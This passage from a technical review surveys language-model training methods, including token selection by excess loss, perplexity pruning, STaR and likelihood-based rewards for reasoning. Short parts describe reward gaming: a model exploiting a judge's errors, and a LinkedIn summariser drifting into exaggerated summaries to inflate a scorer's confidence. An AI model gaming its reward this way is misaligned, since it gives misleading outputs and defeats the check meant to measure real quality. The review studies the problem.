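The current model gives the first two tokens the same probability, about 5%, so its own loss can't be used to choose between them. The reference model gives the step of the proof a probability of 45%, which is good evidence that a model can learn to predict it. The reference model does hardly better than the current model on the phone number. The third token has a low loss under both models, so there is nothing left to gain from training on it.

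Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on Clothing-1M, a million photographs of clothes from the web, many with wrong labels. One classifier needed 30 passes through the data to reach 69% accuracy with random selection and 2 passes with excess loss. Its final accuracy was 72% with excess loss, 70% with random selection and 65% with selection by highest loss. Selecting images by lowest reference loss alone gave only 48%, presumably because this kept selecting images the classifier had already learned.

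On Clothing-1M, a reference model with an accuracy of only 62% was good enough to separate learnable examples from noise. But the shortcuts change which examples the method picks. On a set of handwritten digits, the ranking from the version that used the least compute had a correlation of 0.51 with the ranking from a nearly exact version that used much more.

### From images to tokens

A web page can contain both a useful derivation and a row of forum statistics, so filtering whole pages either keeps useless text or discards useful text. To see how much tokens differ, Lin and colleagues continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on OpenWebMath, a collection of web pages about mathematics, and tracked the loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. The loss fell noticeably on only 26% of them. It stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%. Many of the tokens whose loss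 kept fluctuating came from gibberish, timetables and bibliographies.

Rho-1's reference model starts as a copy of the model that Lin and colleagues want to improve. It trains on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematical text, some selected by people and some generated by GPT models. The main model then trains on OpenWebMath, but in each batch only the tokens with the highest excess loss count towards the average loss that training lowers. The other tokens stay in the text as context. The quota of selected tokens is 60% for TinyLlama and 70% for Mistral-7B, a larger model. If only 26% of tokens show a clear drop in loss during ordinary training, a 60% quota has to include many that the model already predicts well or cannot learn, just as keeping two of the three tokens in the table above would mean keeping the phone number.

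The comparison was with the same models after ordinary training on the same 15 billion tokens. GSM8K is a set of school word problems, MATH a set of competition problems, and the figures are percentages of correct answers after a few worked examples:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 2.9 | 3.2 | 13.4 |
| with ordinary training | 6.4 | 2.4 | 21.6 |
| with Rho-1 | 29.8 | 14.0 | 38.1 |
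| Mistral-7B | 41.2 | 11.6 | 52.0 |
| with ordinary training | 42.9 | 22.2 | 55.8 |
| with Rho-1 | 66.9 | 31.0 | 66.2 |

These differences are very large for a method that changes only which tokens count toward the loss. DeepSeekMath, which is the same size as Mistral-7B, averaged 68.4 after training on 500 billion tokens. Rho-1 also improved TinyLlama's average over fifteen tests by 6.8% compared with ordinary training, using 80 billion tokens of mixed text and code and a more general reference model.

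After Lin and colleagues fine-tuned both versions of each model on 69,000 worked solutions, Rho-1's lead fell to 6.2 points for the small model and 2.7 for the larger one. Fine-tuning probably gave the ordinary models some of what Rho-1 had already learned.

### How much comes from the reference data

The ordinary models in that comparison never had access to the half-billion tokens of chosen mathematics. Rho-1's main model didn't train on them either, but they influenced every choice of which tokens it did train on. The selection therefore reflects what the people who assembled the reference data considered good mathematical text.

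Lin and colleagues also ran a version without any chosen data, using TinyLlama after ordinary training on OpenWebMath as the reference model. They scored tokens by this model's loss and the entropy of its predictions, and kept those where both were fairly low, reasoning that tokens still hard after training are probably noise. The average over six tests rose from 21.5 to 24.8. This was the best of 21 settings, but 19 of them beat ordinary training, so the gain is probably real.

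On the same six tests, Rho-1 with the chosen reference data averages 44.1, roughly 23 points more than ordinary training. The version without that data gains only about 3 points. The two versions also use different scoring rules, so the comparison is approximate, but the gap is large enough that this hardly affects the conclusion. Excess loss in Rho-1 is mainly a way of using a small, well-chosen collection of text to select which words to train on in a much larger one.

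RHO-LOSS needs less outside judgement because its held-out set is a random sample of the same data. Mindermann and colleagues could also do without a separate set by splitting the training data in half and scoring each half with a reference model trained on the other. This works when the goal is to do well on more data of the same kind, but it cannot prioritize proofs over forum signatures if both are equally learnable.

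A benchmark can also supply outside information. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* compares the losses of many existing models on many texts to find texts where a lower loss goes with a higher benchmark score. Training on those texts is effective, and finding them doesn't require training a new language model. But the method relies on the correlation between losses and benchmark scores across models, which can't be computed from a single model's loss.

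### Pruning whole documents

Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, used a reference model without chosen data or subtraction. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on a random part of a corpus, calculated its perplexity on every remaining document, and kept the half with the lowest, middle or highest values. Then they trained a model with a billion parameters on what was left. The scores are averages over 33 question-answering tasks, on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100:

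| Documents kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Lowest perplexity | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Highest perplexity | 15.62 | 14.52 |

The best range depends on the corpus. Keeping the middle half worked best for Dolma but was slightly worse than no pruning for the Pile. Ankner and colleagues have no theory that predicts the right range, so one has to train several models and test them, which again brings in outside information. The search can use smaller models, since the ranges that worked best at one billion parameters also helped at three billion, with gains of 2.04 points on the Pile and 0.59 on Dolma.

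The difference may come from the makeup of the two collections. General web pages account for only 16% of the Pile, which also has a lot of code, scientific papers and legal text, whereas 81% of Dolma comes from a general web crawl. Pruning the Pile nearly doubled the share of its two main web sources and cut the shares of PubMed Central, arXiv and GitHub by at least two thirds. So selecting difficult documents may partly amount to selecting web pages over specialist text, which would suit tests made up largely of general questions. Consistent with this, the three-billion-parameter model's score on symbolic problems fell from 4.88 to 2.91 after pruning.

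Models trained on pruned data were also worse at predicting the original collections. On held-out text from the Pile, pruning raised the one-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 7.83 to 8.51 even as its test scores improved. This is a problem for earlier work that judged pruning by perplexity, including *When Less is More* (2023), which found that larger reference models select better data. On Dolma, the benefit of pruning shrank from 1.51 points to 0.84 when the model trained for five times as long.

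Perplexity has since become less favoured as a filter for whole documents. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes classifiers trained to recognise text that resembles a trusted collection as the most effective filters in practice.

### Selection without a reference model

Because a reference model takes extra work, some researchers have returned to using the model's own uncertainty. *ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) uses the first few layers of the model being trained to score whole passages, keeps those with the highest loss or entropy, and trains only on the hardest tokens within them. GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters trained this way reached the same or better perplexity with less computation. Their scores on other tasks were only competitive, so the method reduces computation more than it improves the model.

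This seems to contradict the disastrous results with mislabelled images, but the difference may be in the kind of noise. A wrong class label trains a classifier on something false, while most of the surprising words in a cleaned web page were written on purpose. *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling* (Srinivasagan, Hartung and Georges, 2026) reports a similar success with models that learn by filling in blanks. Using entropy to decide which words to hide improved the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, by 5%.

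Results from fine-tuning are less encouraging. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tested five ways of choosing examples by difficulty against random choice, across several models and datasets. Random choice was always competitive and often the best. Half of the data was usually enough to match the full set, but difficulty was a poor guide to which examples to drop. These methods did not subtract a reference loss, as Rho-1 does, so the result is stronger evidence against using raw difficulty than against Rho-1.

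### The cost of choosing

Calculating a loss takes about a third of the computation of training on the same example. RHO-LOSS scores ten examples for each one it trains on, so selection takes about 3.3 times as much computation as training. Mindermann and colleagues expected spare machines to do the scoring in parallel, in which case the relevant measure is the number of training steps. RHO-LOSS reduced that number by a factor of 18, averaged over several classifiers on Clothing-1M. It reduced total computation by a factor of only 2.7 in the one case they report.

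*No Train No Gain* (2023) tested RHO-LOSS on language models and counted the computation used to score each batch as part of the training budget. Lin and colleagues say it concluded that batch selection is not computationally efficient. *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (2026) illustrates the problem with a budget of 100 units of computation, 20 of which go to selecting the data. For selection to help, training on the selected data for the remaining 80 units must improve the model more than training on random data for all 100.

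Rho-1 takes less compute to run, because the reference model needs to score each token only once. Its reported token counts understate the compute it uses, however. Lin and colleagues count 9 billion training tokens for TinyLlama instead of 15 billion, although the model still has to process all 15 billion for context. They did not test models with more than 7 billion parameters or training runs of more than 100 billion tokens, and they suggest that very large models may learn to focus on useful text without help.

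### Mistakes that remain in the context

In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured a drawback of leaving the unselected tokens in place. A token's loss measures how well the model predicts it, but the model also uses that token to predict everything after it. If "radio" replaces "kettle" in "She put the kettle on and made tea", the new word fits what comes before, so its loss is moderate, but it misleads the model when it predicts "tea". A random word such as "parliament" would have a much higher loss, and the model might learn to ignore it.

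Yuan and colleagues replaced about 10% of the training tokens with either random tokens or tokens that were plausible according to a small language model. A model trained on clean text had an average loss of 17.4 on the random replacements, 6.6 on the plausible ones and 4.0 on the original tokens. They then trained some models with the replacements only as tokens to predict, and others with the replacements only as context. The random replacements did more harm as tokens to predict, while the plausible ones did more harm as context, and this held across three families of models and a range of sizes.

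Rho-1 can only remove a token from the words the model is trained to predict. When Yuan and colleagues did this at exactly the positions they had corrupted, the harm from plausible replacements did not decrease. Marking the same positions as unreliable in the input undid about 40% of the harm. This doesn't refute Rho-1's gains, since much of what it skips is correct text that has little to do with mathematics. But plausible errors are also hard to find by their loss, and the researchers knew where these errors were because they had inserted them.

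## STaR and its successors: reasoning scored against a known answer

Many datasets give questions with their answers, but few include the reasoning that connects them, because it takes people a long time to write out. Models usually do better on hard questions if they first write some reasoning, called a *thought* or chain of thought. When the answer is known, a model can learn from its own thoughts, provided there is a way to tell good ones from bad. One method has the model write an answer after its thought and checks whether it matches the reference answer. Another puts the reference answer after the thought and measures the model's loss on it. The two methods are closely related, but they diverge when the answers are long.

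### STaR's loop

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, the model behind Toolformer, and a handful of questions with worked reasoning. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model reads the worked examples and a new question, then writes a thought and an answer.
2. If the answer matches the reference answer, the thought and answer join the training set.
3. If it doesn't, the model tries again with the correct answer marked in the question. A thought that now reaches this answer also joins the training set, but without the hint, as if the model had managed alone.
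4. The original GPT-J trains on the collected thoughts, and the resulting model begins the next round.

STaR bootstraps a model by repeating rejection sampling: in each round, the model generates reasoning, and STaR keeps only the reasoning that reaches the known answer for training. Each round trains the original model afresh. This is meant to prevent the overfitting that could result from repeatedly training one model on its own earlier output.

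CommonsenseQA is a set of everyday questions with five options each, such as where you put your grapes just before checking out (in a grocery cart). GSM8K is the set of school word problems that Rho-1 also used. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
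| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

GPT-3, about thirty times larger, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning on answers alone, so the thoughts made up for much of the difference in size. On the word problems, STaR nearly doubled the score of ordinary fine-tuning but still got nine out of ten wrong.

Hints helped most with addition. After one round of training with hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model learned in stages, doing badly on sums of a given length until it could add numbers one digit shorter. After 16 rounds, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy on sums of one to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written reasoning. Hints made little difference on GSM8K because they produced usable reasoning for only 0.5% of the training questions.

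The loop needs a model that sometimes succeeds already. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on addition.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

STaR's filter checks only the answer, so a bad thought can pass if it leads to the right one. On a question with five options, a model that reasons badly will still be right about one time in five. Suppose it reasons soundly in 10% of its attempts at a hard question and guesses in the other 90%. Then 10% of all attempts are right through sound reasoning and 18% are right by luck, so nearly two thirds of the thoughts that pass the filter are bad. That share would be 82% with two options and close to zero with a numerical answer, since lucky guesses would be rare.

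Zelikman and colleagues found many CommonsenseQA examples in which the model reached the right answer through poor reasoning. Often the model stated that the answer must have the property in the question, asserted that one option had it, and picked that option without explaining why. They considered filtering out bad reasoning on questions with few options an open problem. Sampling more varied attempts produced more lucky answers, and models trained on these did worse. On tasks where every line of the written working can be checked, the working also drifted into nonsense and the model stopped improving.

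Hints can cause the same problem, because a model given the answer can write a plausible justification without working it out. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tried hints in early experiments, saw a substantial increase in solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning, and left hints out of their method.

Training made the model's explanations more convincing, though convincing reasoning can still be wrong. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the original's. They also preferred it to explanations that people had written for the same questions, which Zelikman and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of getting good explanations from people.

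### Easy questions and hard ones

The second flaw is that the training set fills up with questions the model can already answer. Without hints, STaR's final training set covered 69.7% of the CommonsenseQA questions but only 25.0% of the GSM8K questions, presumably the easiest ones, and the model learned nothing from the questions left out.

STaR makes one attempt per question, taking the most likely token at each step. ReST-EM, the method of Singh and colleagues, draws many varied attempts, which makes it more likely to solve a hard question at least once. But this can create a different imbalance. Without a cap on examples per question, a question the model solves in 30 of 32 attempts supplies 30 times as many training examples as one it solves only once.

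The EM stands for expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure that alternates two steps. The first forms a target distribution over outputs, proportional to each output's reward times its probability under the current model. The second fits the model to samples from that target. When the reward is one for correct outputs and zero for the rest, rejection sampling draws from this same target. The theory therefore justifies the loop of filtering and retraining, but it does not address whether the reasoning behind a correct answer was sound.

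Singh and colleagues applied ReST-EM to Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 competition problems from MATH and 2,342 programming problems whose solutions could be tested automatically. Training on the models' own correct solutions worked better than training on human-written ones, and larger models gained more. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, perhaps because the models were overfitting to a few thousand problems. Like STaR, ReST-EM retrains the original model each round. Continuing to train the latest model instead gave similar results on the training task but considerably worse results on other tasks.

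Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies the same answer check after every batch. It spread quickly after DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 2025. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reward sources, calls it a strong foundation for mathematics and code.

Comparing each attempt with the group average also reduces the imbalance between easy and hard questions. If a model solves a share $s$ of its attempts, each success has a weight of $1-s$, so the successes together have an effect proportional to $s(1-s)$. This is 0.059 for 30 successes out of 32 and 0.030 for one out of 32, so the imbalance falls from 30 to 1 to about 2 to 1. Questions that the model always or never solves have no effect, so the unsolved ones remain a problem. Correct answers also still get the same reward whether the reasoning behind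 them is good or bad.

Checking the answer is also harder than it sounds. If the reference answer is 8/5, the check should accept 1.6, and outside mathematics the variety of acceptable wordings quickly outgrows any set of rules. One remedy is a second model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing, but this takes memory and the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. (Where no answer is known, some researchers substitute a majority vote among the model's own attempts.)

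### The probability of the right answer

The loss can replace the judge. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, a method in which the model writes its reasoning and stops. A program then appends the reference answer, and the model calculates the probability of that answer in a single pass, which is used as the reward.

It equals the reward that answer matching would give on average. Let $q$ be the question, $z$ the thought and $a^*$ the reference answer. If the model drew its own answer $a$ after the thought, and the reward were 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the expected reward would be

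$$\sum_a p(a \mid q, z)\,\mathbf{1}\{a = a^*\} = p(a^* \mid q, z)$$

because every term is zero except the one for the reference answer. Suppose a thought gives the reference answer a probability of 0.3. Answer matching would then give that thought a reward of 1 about three times in ten and 0 otherwise, whereas VeriFree gives it 0.3 every time. The average is the same without the luck of the draw, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting updates never vary more than those from answer matching.

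The update follows the direction

$$p(a^* \mid q, z)\,\big[\nabla \log p(z \mid q) + \nabla \log p(a^* \mid q, z)\big]$$

The first part makes the thought more likely. The second makes the reference answer more likely after that thought, as ordinary fine-tuning would, but with less weight if the thought leads to a different answer. Zhou and colleagues subtract the average reward of the other attempts at the same question from the weight on the first part. Without this step, final accuracy was over 3 percentage points lower.

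They trained Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects and compared VeriFree with reinforcement learning that used a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The figures are percentages of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test:

| Model size | Before training | With a judge | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| 4 billion | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
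| 8 billion | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |

The two methods perform almost equally well, as the algebra would suggest. VeriFree's main advantage is that it needs no judge, although the 8-billion-parameter model also learned in fewer steps with it. A model trained on data with all the mathematics removed still improved at mathematics, so the benefit extended beyond the subjects in the training data.

The equality holds only if exactly one string counts as correct. Suppose the reference answer is 8/5 and a good thought leads the model to write 1.6 with near certainty. The probability of 8/5 is then close to zero, and the thought gets almost no reward. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with answers shorter than seven tokens, where this should happen less often. Adding other correct forms of the answers in a mathematics dataset improved results only slightly, so the problem seems small for short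 answers, but they did not try long ones.

The thought must also be cut off at the right point. Text tags mark where the answer begins, and the tokenizer may merge the last character of a tag with whatever follows it. The appended answer could then split into tokens in a way the model would never have produced. Zhou and colleagues solved this by ending the thought one character before the end of the tag. Without that adjustment, training became unstable.

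### RLPR and JEPO

Multiplying token probabilities makes the reward sensitive to a single surprising word. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) give the example in *RLPR* of a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first rises to 0.05, the product increases fivefold, from 0.006 to 0.032, but the mean rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR uses the mean as its reward, so an unexpected synonym has little effect on it.

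RLPR then subtracts the score that the answer gets with no thought, much as Toolformer compares a tool result with no call. The subtracted score is the same for every attempt at a question, so it cancels when the update compares each attempt with the group average. The subtraction therefore matters only because RLPR sets negative differences to zero, which gives every thought that is worse than none the same reward. RLPR also skips questions whose rewards hardly vary, since these are usually too easy or too hard.

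Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside mathematics. Its average score on seven tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 40.9 to 53.6, compared with 52.6 for rule-based answer matching, 52.0 for a method with a trained judge and 49.4 for their own run of VeriFree. The lead over rule-based matching was larger for a Llama model, which scored 42.3 against 38.5. Rule-based matching may reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, which would put it at a disadvantage on general questions.

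Even the mean favors the wording of the reference answer. In *DARL*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that such rewards make a model overfit to one phrasing and produce less varied answers. They add a bonus for answers that the model finds less predictable than the reference, up to a limit. The bonus raised the Qwen model's average on six reasoning tests from 50.0 to 51.3, but the Llama model's only from 38.1 to 38.2. On writing tasks, where many answers are acceptable, the gain was 3.35 points.

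JEPO uses the log-probability instead. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, start from the goal of raising the overall log-probability of the reference answer, allowing for every thought the model might write. This is the logarithm of an average over thoughts, which is awkward to optimize directly. The average of the logarithms is easier and can never be larger, a fact known as Jensen's inequality:

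$$\log \mathbb{E}_z\big[p(a^* \mid q, z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log p(a^* \mid q, z)\big]$$

The right side amounts to rewarding each thought with the log-probability it gives the reference answer. The two sides can be far apart. If one thought gives the answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001, the left side is −0.80 and the right side is −3.51, because the second thought dominates the average of the logarithms. To narrow this gap, JEPO averages the probabilities over a small group of thoughts before taking the logarithm.

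Zhou and colleagues object that log-probability rewards may teach a model to disregard its own reasoning. Suppose a thought concludes that 7 apples are left and the reference answer is 6. VeriFree gives this pair little weight in training, because 6 has a low probability after such a thought. A log-probability reward gives the pair full weight, so it trains the model to write 6 after reasoning its way to 7. The objection is reasonable, but they offer it as a hypothesis and did not test it separately.

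### Short answers and long ones

Suppose a better thought raises the probability of a one-token answer from 0.2 to 0.4. Another raises the probability of every token in a 200-token answer from 0.5 to 0.55:

| Reward | Gain on the short answer | Gain on the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | about 10⁻⁵² |
| Mean token probability | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Log-probability | 0.69 | 19.1 |
| Log-probability per token | 0.69 | 0.095 |

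All four rewards increase on the short answer. On the long answer, the probability rises from about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ to 10⁻⁵², a large relative improvement, but the reward is still practically zero. Answer matching has the same problem, because the model would essentially never reproduce 200 tokens exactly. The log-probability adds the small gains from each token instead of multiplying small numbers, so it rises by 200 × log(0.55/0.5), or about 19.

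On short answers, as with the rewards for web searches, the logarithm also gives a lot of credit for gains that leave the answer unlikely. Raising the answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 earns more than three times as much credit as raising it from 0.2 to 0.4.

### A comparison on four datasets

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared these rewards directly in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on four datasets. MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000) have short answers that a program can check. NuminaProof (mathematical proofs) and Alpaca (general instructions with responses) have mostly long answers and about 50,000 training examples each.

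One baseline was ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers without any thoughts. The other was reinforcement learning with exact answer matching. For the short answers the model wrote 32 thoughts per question, and every figure is an average of two runs. *Greedy* accuracy takes the most likely token at each step of the answer, while *sampled* accuracy draws the answer at random according to the model's probabilities:

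| | Before training | Fine-tuning | Matching | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Greedy accuracy (%)** | | | | | |
| Llama, MATH | 17.1 | 14.4 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 43.3 |
| Qwen, MATH | 21.2 | 18.3 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1 | 9.9 | 28.6 | 31.8 | 32.4 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0 | 11.5 | 38.3 | 38.7 | 37.9 |
| **Sampled accuracy (%)** | | | | | |
| Llama, MATH | 10.8 | 10.0 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 34.7 |
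| Qwen, MATH | 16.6 | 12.0 | 55.4 | 53.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 5.2 | 5.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 11.0 | 6.5 | 38.6 | 36.8 | 25.8 |
| **Perplexity of the answer** | | | | | |
| Llama, MATH | 67.3 | 2.6 | 13.9 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen, MATH | 8.9 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 137.3 | 2.7 | 16.9 | 10.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 13.1 | 2.1 | 34.9 | 15.3 | 1.8 |

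The three kinds of reinforcement learning reach similar greedy accuracy, and all do far better than fine-tuning without thoughts. Kwiatkowski and colleagues say that every reward based on the reference answer's probability or log-probability beats matching. This slightly overstates the results, since the log-probability reward scored 0.4 points below matching on Qwen with DeepScaleR, and many of the other differences are within a point or two.

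Piao and Park (*GeneralThinker*, 2026) found much the same with a different mixture of training questions. On mathematics and science, Qwen2.5 averaged 31.48% with the matching reward and 31.49% with the log-probability reward. On general questions, it averaged 34.56% with matching and 36.37% with log-probability. They then gave the model the reference answer as a hint, as STaR does, but only to score thoughts it had written without the hint. Tokens that became more likely when the model could see the answer got more credit. This raised the averages to 33.97% on mathematics and science and 37.04% on general questions.

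In the comparison by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, however, log-probability training trails matching by 7 to 13 points in sampled accuracy. Its perplexity is much lower than matching's and even lower than fine-tuning's, so the thoughts did help to predict the answer. Both results follow from the logarithm, which heavily penalizes a model for giving the correct answer almost no probability. The model therefore learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer. This hedging does no harm when the most likely token is always chosen, but a random draw will sometimes pick one of the alternatives.

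The matching reward does not discourage confident mistakes. On DeepScaleR it nearly tripled Qwen's greedy accuracy, but it also nearly tripled its perplexity, from 13.1 to 34.9. The two rewards work almost equally well for producing a single best answer, but the log-probability reward is probably better for someone who wants to know how far to trust the model's probabilities.

The difference between greedy and sampled answers may also explain an earlier disagreement. Tang and colleagues found plain log-probability rewards weak on MATH, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspect this was because the answers were sampled. In their own runs with four thoughts per question, JEPO did about as well as the plain log-probability reward on greedy accuracy and 3.5 to 6.2 points better on sampled accuracy, perhaps because averaging within the group reduces the penalty for one bad thought.

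### Thoughts that disappear

With long answers there was no program to check correctness, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured perplexity on held-out reference answers. The last two columns give the average length of a thought in tokens, including about five tokens of formatting:

| | Perplexity before training | Fine-tuning | Probability | Log-probability | Thought length before | Length after log-probability training |
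|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 474 | 9 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 | 2.77 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 226 | 5 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 2.56 | 4.84 | 2.56 | 134 | 14 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 2.44 | 3.66 | 2.44 | 84 | 17 |

The models learned nothing about proofs from the probability reward, as expected from the arithmetic. The log-probability reward matched fine-tuning almost exactly, but it did so by eliminating the thoughts. This reduced the method to ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, with much more compute.

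Thoughts also became shorter early in log-probability training on the short answers, but in this case they grew back. Qwen's thoughts on MATH ended at 381 tokens, up from 222 before training. To find out why thoughts shrink, Kwiatkowski and colleagues had the Llama model, before this training, write 1,000 thoughts for each of 100 problems. For a given problem, longer thoughts tended to give the reference answer a lower log-probability. The update compares thoughts on the same problem, so at first it favors the shorter ones. This explains the initial drop but not why only the short-answer thoughts grew back.

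They tried penalizing short thoughts and penalizing the model for moving away from its original behavior. Either penalty kept the thoughts longer but made the predictions worse. Before starting reinforcement learning, they also tried training a model to predict answers that followed its existing thoughts, so that it would already be trained on inputs containing thoughts. Its thoughts then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but its perplexity still only matched fine-tuning.

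Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that long thoughts may take longer to train, or that a model can do much of its reasoning internally while it works through a long answer. The loss may also contribute, because when the model predicts the tenth line of a proof, the nine correct lines before it are already in the context, and the thought can help only with what those lines don't reveal. With a one-token answer, the model sees none of the answer before predicting it. If this is right, a long reference answer makes thoughts look less useful than they would be to a model that had to write the whole proof itself.

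Some evidence suggests that more training would help. Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, and JEPO eventually predicted proofs better than fine-tuning did. The design of the reward may also matter. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, trained Llama and Mistral models on 200,000 mixed questions and report large gains on reasoning tests over fine-tuning. They argue that the mean token probability is prone to collapse because easy tokens dominate it, so an empty thought already scores well. Their best-known remedy gives more weight to tokens that are hard to predict without a thought.

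Like RLPR, they give zero reward to any thought that does no better than an empty one. This floor could matter when every thought on a problem makes the known answer less likely. A plain log-probability reward would then reinforce the least harmful thought, which is often the shortest. With the floor, all the thoughts get zero reward, so training on that problem doesn't change the model. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested the log-probability and the mean probability without such a floor, so their results don't show that thoughts must disappear under every reward of this kind.

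### Summaries that exaggerate

Even when the reward scores a fixed reference answer, the text before that answer can still affect the score in unwanted ways. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem at LinkedIn in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model to summarize a member's profile and recent activity. A larger, frozen model read the summary and a job advertisement and predicted whether the member had applied. The known answer was whether the member had in fact applied.

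One version of the reward was 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Another was the log-probability of the correct prediction minus that of the wrong one. With the log-probability reward, the summaries came to read something like sales talk. One described several categories of job with the phrase "the relevance score for these job types is extremely high" and covered little of the member's profile. A language model scored the summaries for factual accuracy and conciseness, and people checked its verdicts. Summaries trained with the log-probability reward scored 84.7% for accuracy and 75% for conciseness, compared with 89.5% and 94% for those trained with the simpler reward.

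Arora and colleagues attribute this to the log-probability reward favoring whatever makes the prediction more confident. When the larger model gives the correct outcome a probability of 0.9, the simple reward can't increase any further. The difference in log-probabilities is 2.2 at that point, but it more than doubles, to 4.6, if the probability rises to 0.99.

They limited the reward to between −4 and 6, which may have made matters worse. Half of the training examples were jobs that the member had applied for, so a summary that made the larger model always certain that the member had applied would earn 6 on one half and −4 on the other, an average of 1. An uninformative summary would earn 0. Without the limits, extreme overconfidence would have lost as much reward on the wrong predictions as it gained on the right ones.

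Unlike in the other cases, the scoring model here was separate from the one being trained. In STaR's successors, the same model usually writes the thought and scores the answer, so training can also change how it responds to its own thoughts.

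## Quiet-STaR and RLP: reasoning rewarded for predicting ordinary text

STaR and its successors need questions with known answers. Ordinary text also has a known answer at every position, the next word, and writers often leave out reasoning that would make that word easier to predict, such as the intermediate steps of a proof or the reason a recipe calls for cold butter. If a model wrote thoughts as it read, and training rewarded the thoughts that lowered its loss on the words that followed, it might learn to reason from almost any web page.

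### A thought after every token

In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) had a model write a short thought after every token of a passage. Writing the thoughts one after another would take far too long, so the model writes them in parallel, adding one token to every thought at each step. Each thought can draw only on the text before it and its own earlier tokens. Two new tokens mark where a thought starts and ends. Both begin training with the internal representation of the em dash, which writers often use for a pause.

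At first the thoughts make the model's predictions worse, because it has no practice at reading text with thoughts in it. A small extra network, the *mixing head*, softens this. From the model's internal state with and without the thought, it computes a weight $w$ for the prediction without it:

$$\log p_{\text{mix}} = w \log p_{\text{without}} + (1 - w)\log p_{\text{with}}$$

(up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one). When a thought doesn't help, a $w$ close to 1 leaves the prediction almost unchanged.

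The reward depends on several of the true tokens that follow the thought. A thought may rightly suggest that a proof is about to divide both sides by two, and still give no clue whether the sentence starts with "Dividing" or "Now". Scoring a few tokens together makes the exact wording matter less. The model writes more than one thought at each position, and the reward for a thought is

$$r = \log p_{\text{mix}}(\text{next } m \text{ true tokens}) - \text{average for the thoughts at that position}$$

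Suppose the next four tokens have a log-probability of −5 after one thought and −7 after another. The average is −6, so the rewards are 1 and −1. Quiet-STaR makes the better thought more likely but doesn't train on the worse one, because training was more stable without negative rewards. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that this may introduce some bias. Bad thoughts become less likely only indirectly, as in rejection sampling. The model also trains on the text itself with the ordinary loss, which adjusts how much weight the mixing head gives to a thought.

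In one example, after the words "magnesium nitride can be", the model's thought began to write out the reaction of magnesium with nitrogen, which helped it predict that the text would go on to discuss heating the metal. Another useful thought, "in some sense - to be the more difficult", nearly paraphrased the words that came next, "trickiest for students".

### Gains for Mistral 7B

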